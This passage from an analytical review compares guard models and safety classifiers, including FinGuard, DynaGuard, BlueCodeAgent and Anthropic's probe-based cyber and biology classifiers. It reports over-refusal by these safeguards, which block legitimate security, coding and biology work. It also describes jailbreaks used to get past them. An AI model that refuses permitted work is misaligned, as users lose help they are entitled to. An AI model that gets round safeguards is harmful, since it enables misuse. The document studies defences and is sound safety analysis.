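| Qwen3Guard (8B), strict mode | 35.5 | 73.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 23.9 | 28.9 |
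| Qwen3-8B, before training | 16.7 | 22.9 |
| *A guard that flags everything* | 84.4 | 47.2 |

The scores for requests are less impressive than they look, because 73% of the requests break a rule and a guard that flags everything beats every system except FinGuard. The replies are a better test because only 31% of them are harmful. FinGuard leads Qwen3Guard by 12 points on replies. As with ExpGuard, the specialised guard's lead over its main general rival on equal footing is smaller on replies than on requests. Part of Qwen3Guard's deficit may come from using its own list of harms instead of the financial rules.

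The test items still came from the same pipeline as the training data. The pipeline produced several rewordings of each request and sent every request to a range of models. The researchers held out individual request-reply pairs, so the training set may contain rewordings of a test request, or the same request with another model's reply.

In a smaller experiment, the experts wrote 100 rule-breaking requests by hand, based on ten policy documents from sources that FinGuard had not seen. FinGuard caught 52 of them, for an F1 of 68.4. After the team trained it further on requests generated from the new documents, it caught 88. Policy documents alone may therefore be enough to adapt a guard to a new institution.

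But all 100 requests were harmful, so a guard that flags everything would have scored 100. The extra training may have made FinGuard better at spotting violations, or just more likely to flag any request. Dou and colleagues also don't report how any general guard scored on these requests, so the study's only independent test does not compare domain-specific guards with general ones.

The drop to 52 suggests that a narrowly trained guard can perform poorly just outside its training material. *MoMoE* reports a similar trade-off in moderating online forums. It compares two sets of specialist models on 30 Reddit forums not used in training. One set specialises in particular communities and the other in particular kinds of rule violation. The community specialists reached the highest score, 0.72 against 0.67, but the violation specialists performed more steadily across forums.

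FinGuard's financial training did not harm its general safety performance. On eight public safety tests it averaged 81.0 for requests and 82.4 for replies, slightly above its starting model. Qwen3Guard, a general guard, scored higher, at 86.8 and 85.9. A bank that replaced its general guard with FinGuard would catch more financial violations but miss more violations of other kinds.

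## Can a general model do as well when it is given the domain's rules?

A guard trained for one field needs hundreds or thousands of labelled examples, and its developers may have to train it again for new rules, as Dou and colleagues did with FinGuard. Developers can instead give a capable general model the written rules each time it judges something. A bank or hospital could then change its policy by editing a page of text. This works only if the model applies the written rules rather than the categories it learned in training.

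### Guards that read a policy

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, an open guard model with versions of roughly 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the guard takes a policy that the developer writes and the content to judge. It reasons in writing about how the policy applies and then gives a verdict. A video game forum, for instance, could write a policy against posts about cheating in the game.

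A conventional classifier learns from examples that people have labelled according to a policy. It isn't given the policy itself, so it has to infer the rule from what the harmful examples have in common.

OpenAI had already built an internal version called Safety Reasoner. Its training began with reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for matching the judgements of human experts. These guards therefore also have special training, but in applying policies rather than in one field.

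OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares the guards with general models that received the same policies. In the hardest test, each model judged content under several policies at once, and an answer counted only if it was right under all of them. The other two columns give F1 scores out of 100 on public collections of ordinary online text.

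| Model | Right under every policy | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7 | 75.9 |

The figures in the first column look low partly because the scoring is strict. A model that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies would get all five right only 47% of the time, if its errors were independent. Training in applying policies added about 14 points to the larger open model and 11 to the smaller one. Without that training, the much larger general model gpt-5-thinking came within about three points of the 120b guard, and beat it on ToxicChat.

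OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, and may be worth building for complex risks. The safeguard model is also slow and needs a lot of computing power. In some of OpenAI's launches, safety reasoning used up to 16% of all computing power. OpenAI recommends the safeguard model for harms that change quickly, for fields too subtle for a small classifier, for developers who lack examples, and for cases where a good explanation matters more than speed.

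The guard's explanations need some caution, because its written reasoning can contain language that doesn't come from the policy it was asked to apply. The guard also needs a well-written policy, and OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offers ready-written ones for protecting teenagers.

### Training on rules instead of harms

Many rules that matter to a business have nothing to do with the usual harms. A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for refunds that its chatbot mistakenly offered, and no standard guard has a category for refunds. In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) at the University of Maryland and the bank Capital One built a guard for rules of this kind.

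DynaGuard's training data began with about 500 handwritten rules. Language models expanded these to 5,000, which were then combined into 40,000 policies. Models also wrote conversations in which a company's chatbot followed or broke each policy. GPT-4o labelled the conversations one rule at a time, because models judge rules most accurately that way. DynaGuard was trained on the harder task of checking a whole policy at once. The test set, DynaBench, has 543 conversations based on handwritten descriptions, and none of its rules appear in the training data.

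In the most useful experiment, Hoover and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on different data. The table gives F1 scores out of 100.

| Training data | General safety test (WildGuard) | Unfamiliar rules (DynaBench) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0 | 26.7 |
| Safety examples only | 79.6 | 33.3 |
| Varied rules only | 68.0 | 75.4 |
| Both, with twice as many examples | 74.5 | 71.8 |

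Training on harms did very little to help the model follow unfamiliar rules. Training on rules improved its detection of harms a good deal, even though the rules included no list of harms, but safety examples still worked better for that task. Applying a written policy therefore seems to be a separate skill, which a guard model doesn't gain from training on one subject.

The 8-billion-parameter DynaGuard, trained on both kinds of data, scored 73.1 on DynaBench. GPT-4o-mini scored 70.1 with the same rules, and WildGuard scored 20.9. Llama Guard 3 scored only 13.1 even though the researchers had entered the policy as a custom category, which suggests that editing its list of categories has little effect on what it flags.

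DynaGuard's lead over GPT-4o-mini is small. Because 267 of the 543 conversations break a rule, a guard that flagged every conversation would score 65.9. But DynaGuard does distinguish conversations that break a rule from those that don't. In a later test by another team, it judged 80% of the conversations correctly. It also takes little compute to run, since it scored 72.5 even without writing out its reasoning.

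### Newer guards and longer policies

Policies for AI agents have to cover actions as well as words. Sending a document to a customer may be routine at one company and forbidden at another. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained guards on records of agents' actions, with policies of up to 100 rules. For some training examples, they changed only the policy, so that the same record required a different verdict, and for others they changed only the agent's actions.

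GPT-5.2 also received the same policies, without any special training. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, and the last row is calculated from the make-up of the test sets.

| Guard | AdaGuard's own test | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard (8B) | 88.7 | 76.1 |
| DynaGuard (8B) | 67.0 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 79.7 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 38.9 | 4.4 |
| *A guard that flags everything* | 66.7 | 65.9 |

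GPT-5.2, a general model, did reasonably well on both DynaBench and AdaGuard's test, and it beat the specialised guards on DynaBench. But it flagged far too many permitted records on AdaGuard's test, about 42% compared with AdaGuard's 3%. DynaGuard's F1 on AdaGuard's test was no better than it would get by flagging every record. Qwen3Guard was given each policy as background but still judged records by its fixed list of harms, and it caught only 6 of the 267 violations in DynaBench.

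*SingGuard* (2026) also confirms that putting a policy in the prompt does not ensure that a model follows it. The paper describes a guard from Ant Group that handles images as well as text and was trained on content whose correct label changes with the rules. The guard's accuracy under changing rules was 74%, compared with 65% for the starting model. *UniGuard* (2026) reports that adding policies from one benchmark's training set raised a small guard's score on that benchmark from 64.8 to 70.3, but made little difference on two others.

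Narrow training can make a model worse at following instructions. In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, Martin and Roger (2026) trained a model to recognise requests for cyberattacks. When they then asked it whether the user was French, it kept flagging cyberattacks. The same kind of training did help on a related task, spotting dangerous actions by AI agents, with 75% of the improvement that came from training on that task directly. Further training on ordinary instructions largely fixed the problem with following instructions.

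Real policies also contain exceptions, and models handle these badly. In *SafePyramid* (2026), Zhang, He and colleagues gave models 1,000 conversations in ten areas, including fraud, privacy and specialised advice, and asked them to list exactly which rules each conversation broke. At the easiest level, a policy has about 16 independent rules. The next level adds exceptions and conditions, bringing the total to about 29 rules. The hardest level restates the policy using invented concepts that cannot have appeared in any model's training data.

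GPT-5.5 produced a perfect list in 54.0% of cases at the first level, 35.3% at the second and 12.9% at the third. One common mistake was to apply an exception because a single phrase seemed to match it, although the rest of the conversation ruled it out. The table uses a more lenient score out of 100 that also gives credit for nearly correct lists. Some models judged the whole policy at once, and others judged one rule at a time, with the relevant parts of the policy already arranged for them.

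| Model and method | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 70.7 | 56.8 | 32.9 |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 64.5 | 69.9 | 32.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 56.8 | 12.1 | 2.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 65.3 | 64.7 | 27.2 |
| DynaGuard (8B), one rule at a time | 17.1 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

OpenAI's guard performs very poorly when it has to work out how 29 rules interact, but it comes close to GPT-5.5 when it gets them one at a time. An operator could therefore get much better results from it by splitting up the policy, though the guard would have to make about 29 judgements per conversation instead of one. The scores may slightly understate how well all the models did, because the answers counted as correct came from other language models, and experts who checked a sample agreed with over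 90% of them.

Careful reading may become faster. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, trained a small guard model to reason in ten internal steps instead of written sentences. It ran about 11 times faster than a reasoning model of the same size.

### BlueCodeAgent writes its rules case by case

None of these policies was written for software security, where a complete set of rules would be very long. *BlueCodeAgent* (Guo, Nie and colleagues, ICML 2026) avoids this problem by writing a few rules for each item it judges. It uses general models without further training, so its rules and checking method are domain-specific but its models' training data is not.

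The team first built a library of known cases. A model with few restrictions wrote requests for biased code, covering many combinations of personal characteristics and settings. For malicious requests, an agent reworded simple examples with jailbreak tools until they got past a target model. GPT-4o wrote pairs of programs, one with a security flaw and one without. BlueCodeAgent then judges a new item in four steps:

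1. It finds the three cases in the library that most resemble the item.
2. GPT-4o turns those cases into short rules about what is safe and unsafe.
3. A general model judges the item with the rules in front of it.
4. If the item is a program and the model reports a flaw, Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes a test and runs it in a sandbox. A final judgement takes the result into account.

Programs judged safe at the third step never reach the fourth, so the fourth step can cancel false alarms but cannot find flaws that the third missed.

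The next table gives F1 scores, from 0 to 1, for four kinds of harmful request. RedCode and RMCBench are existing collections of malicious requests that the team made harder with its jailbreak tools.

| Guard | Malicious code (RedCode) | Malicious code (RMCBench) | Biased code | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueCodeAgent | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Three general models voting | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
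| PurpCode (14B) | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 0.18 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| LlamaFirewall | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.08 |

The library and the test mostly covered different kinds of malware, so BlueCodeAgent was not simply looking up the answers. On RedCode, for instance, the library had adware and rootkits, and the test had ransomware and spyware, though both included viruses.

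However, the harmless requests in these tests come from MBPP, a collection of simple Python exercises. A request for ransomware is much easier to distinguish from a beginner's exercise than from a request for backup software. The perfect score is therefore weak evidence of how BlueCodeAgent would treat legitimate security work.

An example in the BlueCodeAgent paper suggests that the system might refuse legitimate requests. The request is for a Python program that encodes a file and displays a password window. GPT-4o complied when it had no rules. BlueCodeAgent's rules counted the combination of encoding and password protection as one sign of malice and the lack of a stated reason as another, so it refused. A programmer who wanted to protect a folder of tax returns could easily make the same request.

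BlueCodeAgent still achieved a perfect score of 1.00 on RedCode when Guo and colleagues replaced its carefully built library with 2,182 general questions and answers about computer security. GPT-4o alone scored 0.88. Almost any rules about security may be enough for a perfect score on this test.

Unsuitable rules can make results worse, though. When its library held the general questions, BlueCodeAgent scored 0.80 on prompt injection, compared with 0.84 for GPT-4o alone and 0.96 for GPT-4o with a simple safety reminder.

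Tests drawn from other teams' benchmarks gave mixed results. On biased requests, the original BlueCodeAgent raised GPT-4o's score from 0.04 to 0.92, a far larger gain than on the team's own test. On prompt injection, it raised the score only from 0.04 to 0.40.

### Results on vulnerable code

Finished programs were much harder. The test has 140 flawed programs and 140 repaired ones, covering 14 types of weakness, none of which appear in the library. Three static analysers scored between 0.01 and 0.22. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.00 and LlamaFirewall 0.06, while BlueCodeAgent scored 0.68 with GPT-4o and 0.77 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

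The static analysers probably did badly because many of these weaknesses, such as a missing permission check, depend on what a program is supposed to allow. A program with such a weakness may contain no suspicious function for a scanner to match.

The comparison with static analysers makes BlueCodeAgent look better than it is, because a guard that flagged all 280 programs would score 0.67. The full results show only a small difference between BlueCodeAgent and the models it uses. The last row and the column of correct verdicts are calculated from the published counts.

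| Model and method | Flawed programs flagged | Repaired programs flagged | Correct verdicts, of 280 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 121 | 116 | 145 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o with testing | 112 | 97 | 155 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o with similar examples | 130 | 129 | 141 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o with rules | 129 | 120 | 149 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o with rules and testing | 128 | 109 | 159 | 0.68 |
| Claude alone | 116 | 54 | 202 | 0.75 |
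| Claude with testing | 111 | 42 | 209 | 0.76 |
| Claude with similar examples | 117 | 44 | 213 | 0.78 |
| Claude with rules | 123 | 62 | 201 | 0.76 |
| Claude with rules and testing | 119 | 50 | 209 | 0.77 |
| *A guard that flags everything* | 140 | 140 | 140 | 0.67 |

The full system raised accuracy from 52% to 57% with GPT-4o and from 72% to 75% with Claude. With GPT-4o, it still flagged 78% of the repaired programs, which is too many false alarms for practical use.

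The rules made both models flag more programs, whether flawed or repaired, and testing made them flag fewer. Claude, the stronger model, gave as many correct verdicts with testing alone as with the full system, and slightly more when it was shown the three similar programs without turning them into rules. The case for writing rules is therefore weak for Claude.

Guo and colleagues say that testing reduced false positives by an average of 19.3%, which matches their results for testing without the rules. The full system reduced them by only 6% with GPT-4o and 7% with Claude, because the rules added back some false positives.

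These gains could be due to chance. If each version had judged a separate set of 280 programs, a difference at least as large as GPT-4o's gain of 14 correct verdicts would appear about 23% of the time without any real improvement, and one at least as large as Claude's gain of 7 would appear about 50% of the time.

Both versions judged the same programs, so a sharper test would count only the programs that one version got right and the other got wrong. The gain with GPT-4o would be convincing if there were no more than about 40 of these, and the limit for Claude is 9. The actual counts can't be worked out from the published totals, and the paper reports no repeated runs.

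A second test, on 57 programs from the CWEval benchmark, is inconclusive. BlueCodeAgent with GPT-4o scored 0.73, up from 0.66 for GPT-4o alone, but flagging every program would score 0.72.

Rules helped more when they came from the same category of risk as the item under test. For vulnerable code, the average gain in F1 was 0.09 with rules from the same type of weakness and 0.04 with rules from other types. The same pattern held for biased requests, prompt injection and both sets of malicious requests, where the largest difference was between a gain of 0.34 with rules from the same category and 0.23 with rules from others. The comparison required dividing the data differently, so the test items were not identical. Even so, it suggests that operators should make sure the library covers the weaknesses their own software is likely to have.

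One harmless program from the test shows why rules alone helped so little. It lets ordinary users see their own profile and lets an administrator see everyone's. GPT-4o wrongly reported a missing permission check. BlueCodeAgent then supplied rules that described this exact arrangement as safe. GPT-4o wrote that the program seemed to follow them but reported the flaw again, partly because someone might add unsafe code later. Claude then wrote tests that tried to open profiles as an administrator, as a user and as a stranger, which is a more reliable way to find out whether the check works.

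The Poly-Guard results left open whether guards miss vulnerable code because their rules have no category for it. Even when GPT-4o was told to look for vulnerabilities and given rules about them, it could not tell most repaired programs from flawed ones, so adding such a category to a general guard would probably not be enough.

BlueCodeAgent took about 29 seconds per program, including 21 for the sandbox test. That is fast enough when a team reviews code before adding it to a project, but too slow when a programmer is waiting for the next line.

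### Choosing between training and rules

A better base model may matter more than either. In the test on vulnerable code, Claude alone gave 57 more correct verdicts than GPT-4o alone, about four times the gain from adding BlueCodeAgent to GPT-4o. A current model might leave fewer errors for rules to correct and might also use the rules better. Guo and colleagues tried GPT-5 only for writing the rules, and its rules were wordier than GPT-4o's and not clearly better.

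Newer general models have caught up with some trained guards, as GPT-5.2 did with DynaGuard, but a stronger model isn't always enough. GPT-5.2, working from written instructions, did worse than the tiny guard that Lakara and colleagues trained on a bank's own queries, and GPT-5.5 mishandled ordinary exceptions.

Some of the advantage of training may come from learning the expected form of the answer. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026) describes a small model that sorted documents into 51 fixed subcategories. It beat leading general models by 15 to 20 points on the main benchmark and by 7.4 points on real data. GPT-5 lost points by returning subcategories that were not on the list. A developer could prevent that mistake without training by restricting the model's answers to the list.

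A rule can forbid hiding losses from investors, but the model still has to recognise when someone is hiding a loss. Training on domain data from Choi and colleagues helped ExpGuard, a small guard model, interpret specialist terms. A large general model can probably interpret those terms already, so a written policy may be enough in finance or law. Hardly any published tests compare a current general model given the full rules with a guard trained on the same field, using test items from neither model's developers.

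Until someone directly compares a general model given written rules with a trained guard, practical considerations favour written rules where a policy changes often or examples are scarce, and a trained guard where the rules are stable and traffic is heavy. For vulnerable code, the evidence favours spending the effort on running the program.

An operator can also combine domain-specific classifiers with a model that is given the rules. In biology and self-harm, OpenAI first uses small, fast classifiers to pick out content on the subject, and Safety Reasoner then checks only that content against a detailed policy. This saves most of the cost, but the classifiers need very high recall because Safety Reasoner never checks the content they miss.

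## How do the leading AI companies guard models trained on both text and code?

The leading companies sell the same model to hospitals, law firms and software teams, so they match its safeguards to the subject of each request. Anthropic's Claude models are the clearest example because the company has described how it does this in two research papers and a series of help pages.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

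Anthropic's method combines written rules with training. It starts with a constitution, a list in ordinary language of what a classifier should allow and what it should block. In the rules on chemical weapons, the allowed subjects include high-school chemistry and common medications, and the blocked ones include purifying restricted chemicals. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, turned such rules into a pair of trained classifiers:

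1. A language model trained to be helpful but not to refuse writes requests on the subjects in the constitution, with harmless and harmful answers.
2. Other models translate and paraphrase these examples and apply known jailbreak techniques to them, so that the classifiers meet the same content in many forms.
3. A model invents further attacks from descriptions of known ones.
4. The researchers add large collections of harmless requests and fine-tune the classifiers on all this material.

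Changing a rule therefore means generating new examples and retraining the classifiers. A guard such as gpt-oss-safeguard doesn't need retraining when a rule changes, because it takes its policy as input each time it runs.

One classifier checks the request before the main model answers, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it. After every token, the second classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate exceeds a set threshold. Users can therefore see the beginning of an answer before the classifier has checked the rest.

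Anthropic offered outsiders up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to most harmful questions in a field. It invited 405 people, who spent an estimated 4,720 hours on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody got answers to all ten with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

The system in that contest was a prototype that refused far too many harmless requests. A later version added only 0.38 percentage points to the share of real traffic that Claude refused, and 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. Sharma and colleagues tested this version with automated attacks instead of the human testers who had attacked the prototype. It refused over 95% of the automated attacks, compared with 14% for the unguarded model.

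### A cheaper check in two stages

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced the compute required in three steps. They first replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the request and the answer together, because an answer can be hard to judge without its question. This was more robust but used 50% more compute. They then added a small classifier that screens all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a larger one. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because a flag leads only to a second check.

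The last step replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, which reads the activations that the main model computes anyway. For each token, the probe calculates

probability of harm = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*),

where *a* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of learned weights, *b* is a constant, and σ converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. On an open model with 27 billion parameters, this takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

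Training a probe to give early warnings is difficult because each training conversation has only one label. If two conversations open with the same harmless question and only one turns dangerous, ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% estimate of danger for the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues gave most weight to the points where the probe's scores were highest, so it could give the opening a low score without a penalty. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens to stop one odd word from triggering a block.

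In the final system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and a weighted average of the two scores decides the outcome. The probe and classifier do better together than either does alone, apparently because they tend to make different mistakes.

| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts | Real requests refused |
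|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on request and answer | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The reduction in added compute is the best-supported of these results. If the old system added about 24% to the compute needed to run the model, as in the 2025 study, the new one would add less than 1%.

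The fall in refusals is smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%. These rates count all blocked requests, including harmful ones, so they don't measure wrongful refusals exactly.

The evidence on robustness is encouraging but thin. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the final system, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the old one. At the old rate, they would have expected 3.7 serious weaknesses in 198,000 attempts, and would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. They found no universal jailbreak for the final system, but experts working outside the contest found some for the two-classifier version, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

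OpenAI's two-stage safeguard for biology, described earlier, first sorts content by topic, whereas Anthropic's first stage checks for jailbreak attempts. Sorting by topic makes sense for a subject most users never raise. It would screen out far fewer requests in a programming assistant, where almost every request is about code.

Both of Anthropic's studies tested questions about weapons of mass destruction. Neither measured how well the method separates legitimate programming from preparations for a cyberattack.

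### What triggers the classifiers on Claude

Anthropic applied the approach to cybersecurity and biology when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and its restricted counterpart, Mythos, are still the same model in version 5.2, and Fable has the stronger safeguards.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* lists what the classifiers detect. The cyber classifier covers offensive techniques, such as building malware or exploits (programs or inputs that take advantage of a flaw). The biology classifier covers much of virology, toxicology, drug design and molecular design, so Anthropic advises professional biologists not to rely on Fable. Other safeguards cover some work on building advanced language models and attempts to extract Claude's reasoning.

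When the cyber classifier blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Blocked biology requests go to the newer Opus 5. The difference probably reflects the two models' cybersecurity abilities, because Opus 5 has its own cyber classifier, which also sends flagged requests to Opus 4.8. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that this classifier follows the two-stage design, in which a probe checks every request and a second model judges what the probe flags. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the company sets these safeguards according to the model's abilities.

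The fallback makes a false alarm less disruptive, since the user still gets an answer, though from a weaker model. Anthropic's apps notify the user of the switch, and the rest of the conversation stays on the weaker model unless the user changes back. Developers who call Claude from their own programs through the API have to set up the fallback themselves. According to Anthropic, they receive a label such as "cyber" or "bio" that identifies the classifier. These blocks are separate from the model's own refusals.

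Fable 5 did not at first tell users when it gave them deliberately weaker help with developing advanced language models. Willison recounts that, after an outcry, Anthropic apologised and promised to make this fallback visible, as it was for some other subjects.

The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories. This matters most for a coding agent, which may read thousands of lines that the user has never seen. An old security test or a web page can trigger a block even if the request itself would not.

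Anthropic trained the cyber classifiers for Fable 5 to distinguish four categories of use, from clearly dangerous to clearly benign. The examples in the table come from van de Meer's *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (2026) and IT Brief New Zealand.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, stealing data on a large scale | Block for everyone |
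| High-risk dual use | Exploiting a flaw during an authorised test, building attack tools | Block unless Anthropic has verified the user |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow in principle, but often blocked as a precaution |
| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, patching, responding to an attack | Allow, with some false alarms |

Anthropic calls the precaution in the third row a safety margin. The company sets the classifier's boundary among requests that are very likely harmless, so a dangerous request has to look quite innocent to get through.

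Better rules can help a classifier block fewer harmless requests. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, then retrained the classifier. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85%, mostly on everyday health and educational questions. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally blocked harmful and dual-use research, but it doesn't report how many such requests either version missed.

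### Why code is the hard case

Requests about biology can also be ambiguous. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. But far fewer people need that kind of knowledge than need to know how software attacks work.

The owner of the mailing-list page with the unsafe database query might ask whether a visitor could delete every user, and for an input that proves it. An attacker with a copy of the code could send an identical request. A correct answer to either would identify the flaw and supply an input that confirms it. The owner would then repair the page, while the attacker would use the input on the live site.

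A better classifier cannot remove this difficulty, because the difference is who controls the website and what they do next. Anthropic's usage policy expressly permits people to test systems they own, as KIberblick's *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (2026) points out, but a filter cannot determine who owns the code. Stating a purpose in the request helps little, since an attacker can type the same words.

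Anthropic's billing rules suggest that its cyber classifier has a higher false positive rate than its other classifiers. The company charges for some requests it blocks before Claude has written anything, including those about biology and building language models, because its false positive rates are lowest in those categories. It does not charge for cyber requests blocked at that stage.

The classifiers' rules and training data are specific to each domain, but the classifiers still work by analyzing a conversation and the model's activations. They don't run the program, and they address only misuse, not accidental flaws.

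### Access for verified users

Anthropic also checks the user, because the content of a request cannot show who is asking or why. On 6 October 2026 it expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which gives approved security workers access to its strongest models with fewer blocks. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists the terms of the programme's three tiers.

| Tier | Work it permits | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
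|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming that a flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on computer systems, writing exploits and attack tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems, such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | 25 | None |

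Each requirement provides information that the text of a request cannot. Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while organisations also give a business registration number. An in-house team that wants Red Team Access must confirm that someone with authority over the system approves each test in advance. A testing firm can submit a professional accreditation or evidence that it was publicly credited for reporting a vulnerability.

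After approval, most members must let Anthropic retain their data so that it can watch for misuse, and the company can withdraw access. Some activities stay forbidden in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data. Approval also leaves in place the biology safeguards, which a separate Life Sciences Verification Program covers.

Anthropic vets members of the top tier together with US officials, according to the Reuters report in Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). Members of Project Glasswing, an earlier scheme for organisations that protect critical software, will move into this tier. OpenAI also runs a trusted access programme for security work.

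Anthropic's other approach restricts what a user can receive instead of checking who the user is. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from direct access to the model, because a malicious user can then steer it. In Claude Security, a product for business customers, Mythos scans a company's code and returns a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested repairs. The customer cannot ask Mythos to write an exploit. This reduces the risk, but a detailed description of a flaw could still help an attacker.

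### The dispute over blocked security work

Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards hinder legitimate users. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) states that the company's generally available models have "conservative cyber safeguards that block most cyber work". Its help pages, however, tell users that they can review code, patch known flaws and sort security alerts without joining the verification programme. Both statements may be accurate if "cyber work" mostly means professional security testing, but a programmer could easily read them as contradictory.

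At launch, the safeguards on Fable 5 intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). This figure is not directly comparable to the 0.05% refusal rate in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which counts single requests. If each of 100 requests in a session had a 0.05% chance of being blocked, independently of the others, about 4.9% of sessions would contain at least one block. The session figure is also an average over all users, and security professionals can expect far more interruptions than someone who uses Claude to write letters.

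Anthropic then made the blocking stricter. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) recounts that the US government placed export controls on both models on 12 June, three days after the launch, and that Anthropic suspended the models. Researchers at Amazon had reported a jailbreak that led Fable 5 to identify vulnerabilities and, in one case, supply an exploit. The models returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

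Security workers had complained from the start. Valentina Palmiotti of IBM's X-Force security team found that Fable rejected any request even loosely connected with cybersecurity, including one to read a blog post, according to The Context's *Fable's Guardrails Are Blocking the Security Researchers Who Want to Use It* (2026). Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

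In *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), ./techtipsy, a senior product engineer, describes asking Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in a product they were working on. Claude found a flaw that needed a one-line repair, but the safeguards then blocked the work. The engineer objected to handing over an ID, giving up control of data and waiting for permission to protect the service. They used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that anyone can download, to confirm the flaw, help repair it and check the result.

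This is a single case, and the post doesn't name the Claude model involved. It did receive more than 500 points on the technology forum Hacker News, according to KIberblick.

Van de Meer, a German security researcher, takes the opposite view after a similar experience. Opus 5.5 stopped mid-session when he had no offensive work in mind, and Claude's safeguards had also interrupted him several times while he traced a software crash. He applied for verification and still thinks the barrier is right, writing that its absence would have worried him more.

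Anthropic's main reply is that it chose to release early and refine later. It says that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Newer versions block less. In September, the company told users to expect about 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions and, for some users, about 60% fewer on cybersecurity. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks in early tests of Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1. Cyber blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%.

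If cyber and biology accounted for all the blocks, those percentages and the overall reduction of 55% imply that cyber made up about three quarters of them. The figures don't show how many of the remaining blocks are mistakes. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, but a drop in blocks can't establish that, because a classifier that missed more attacks would also block less.

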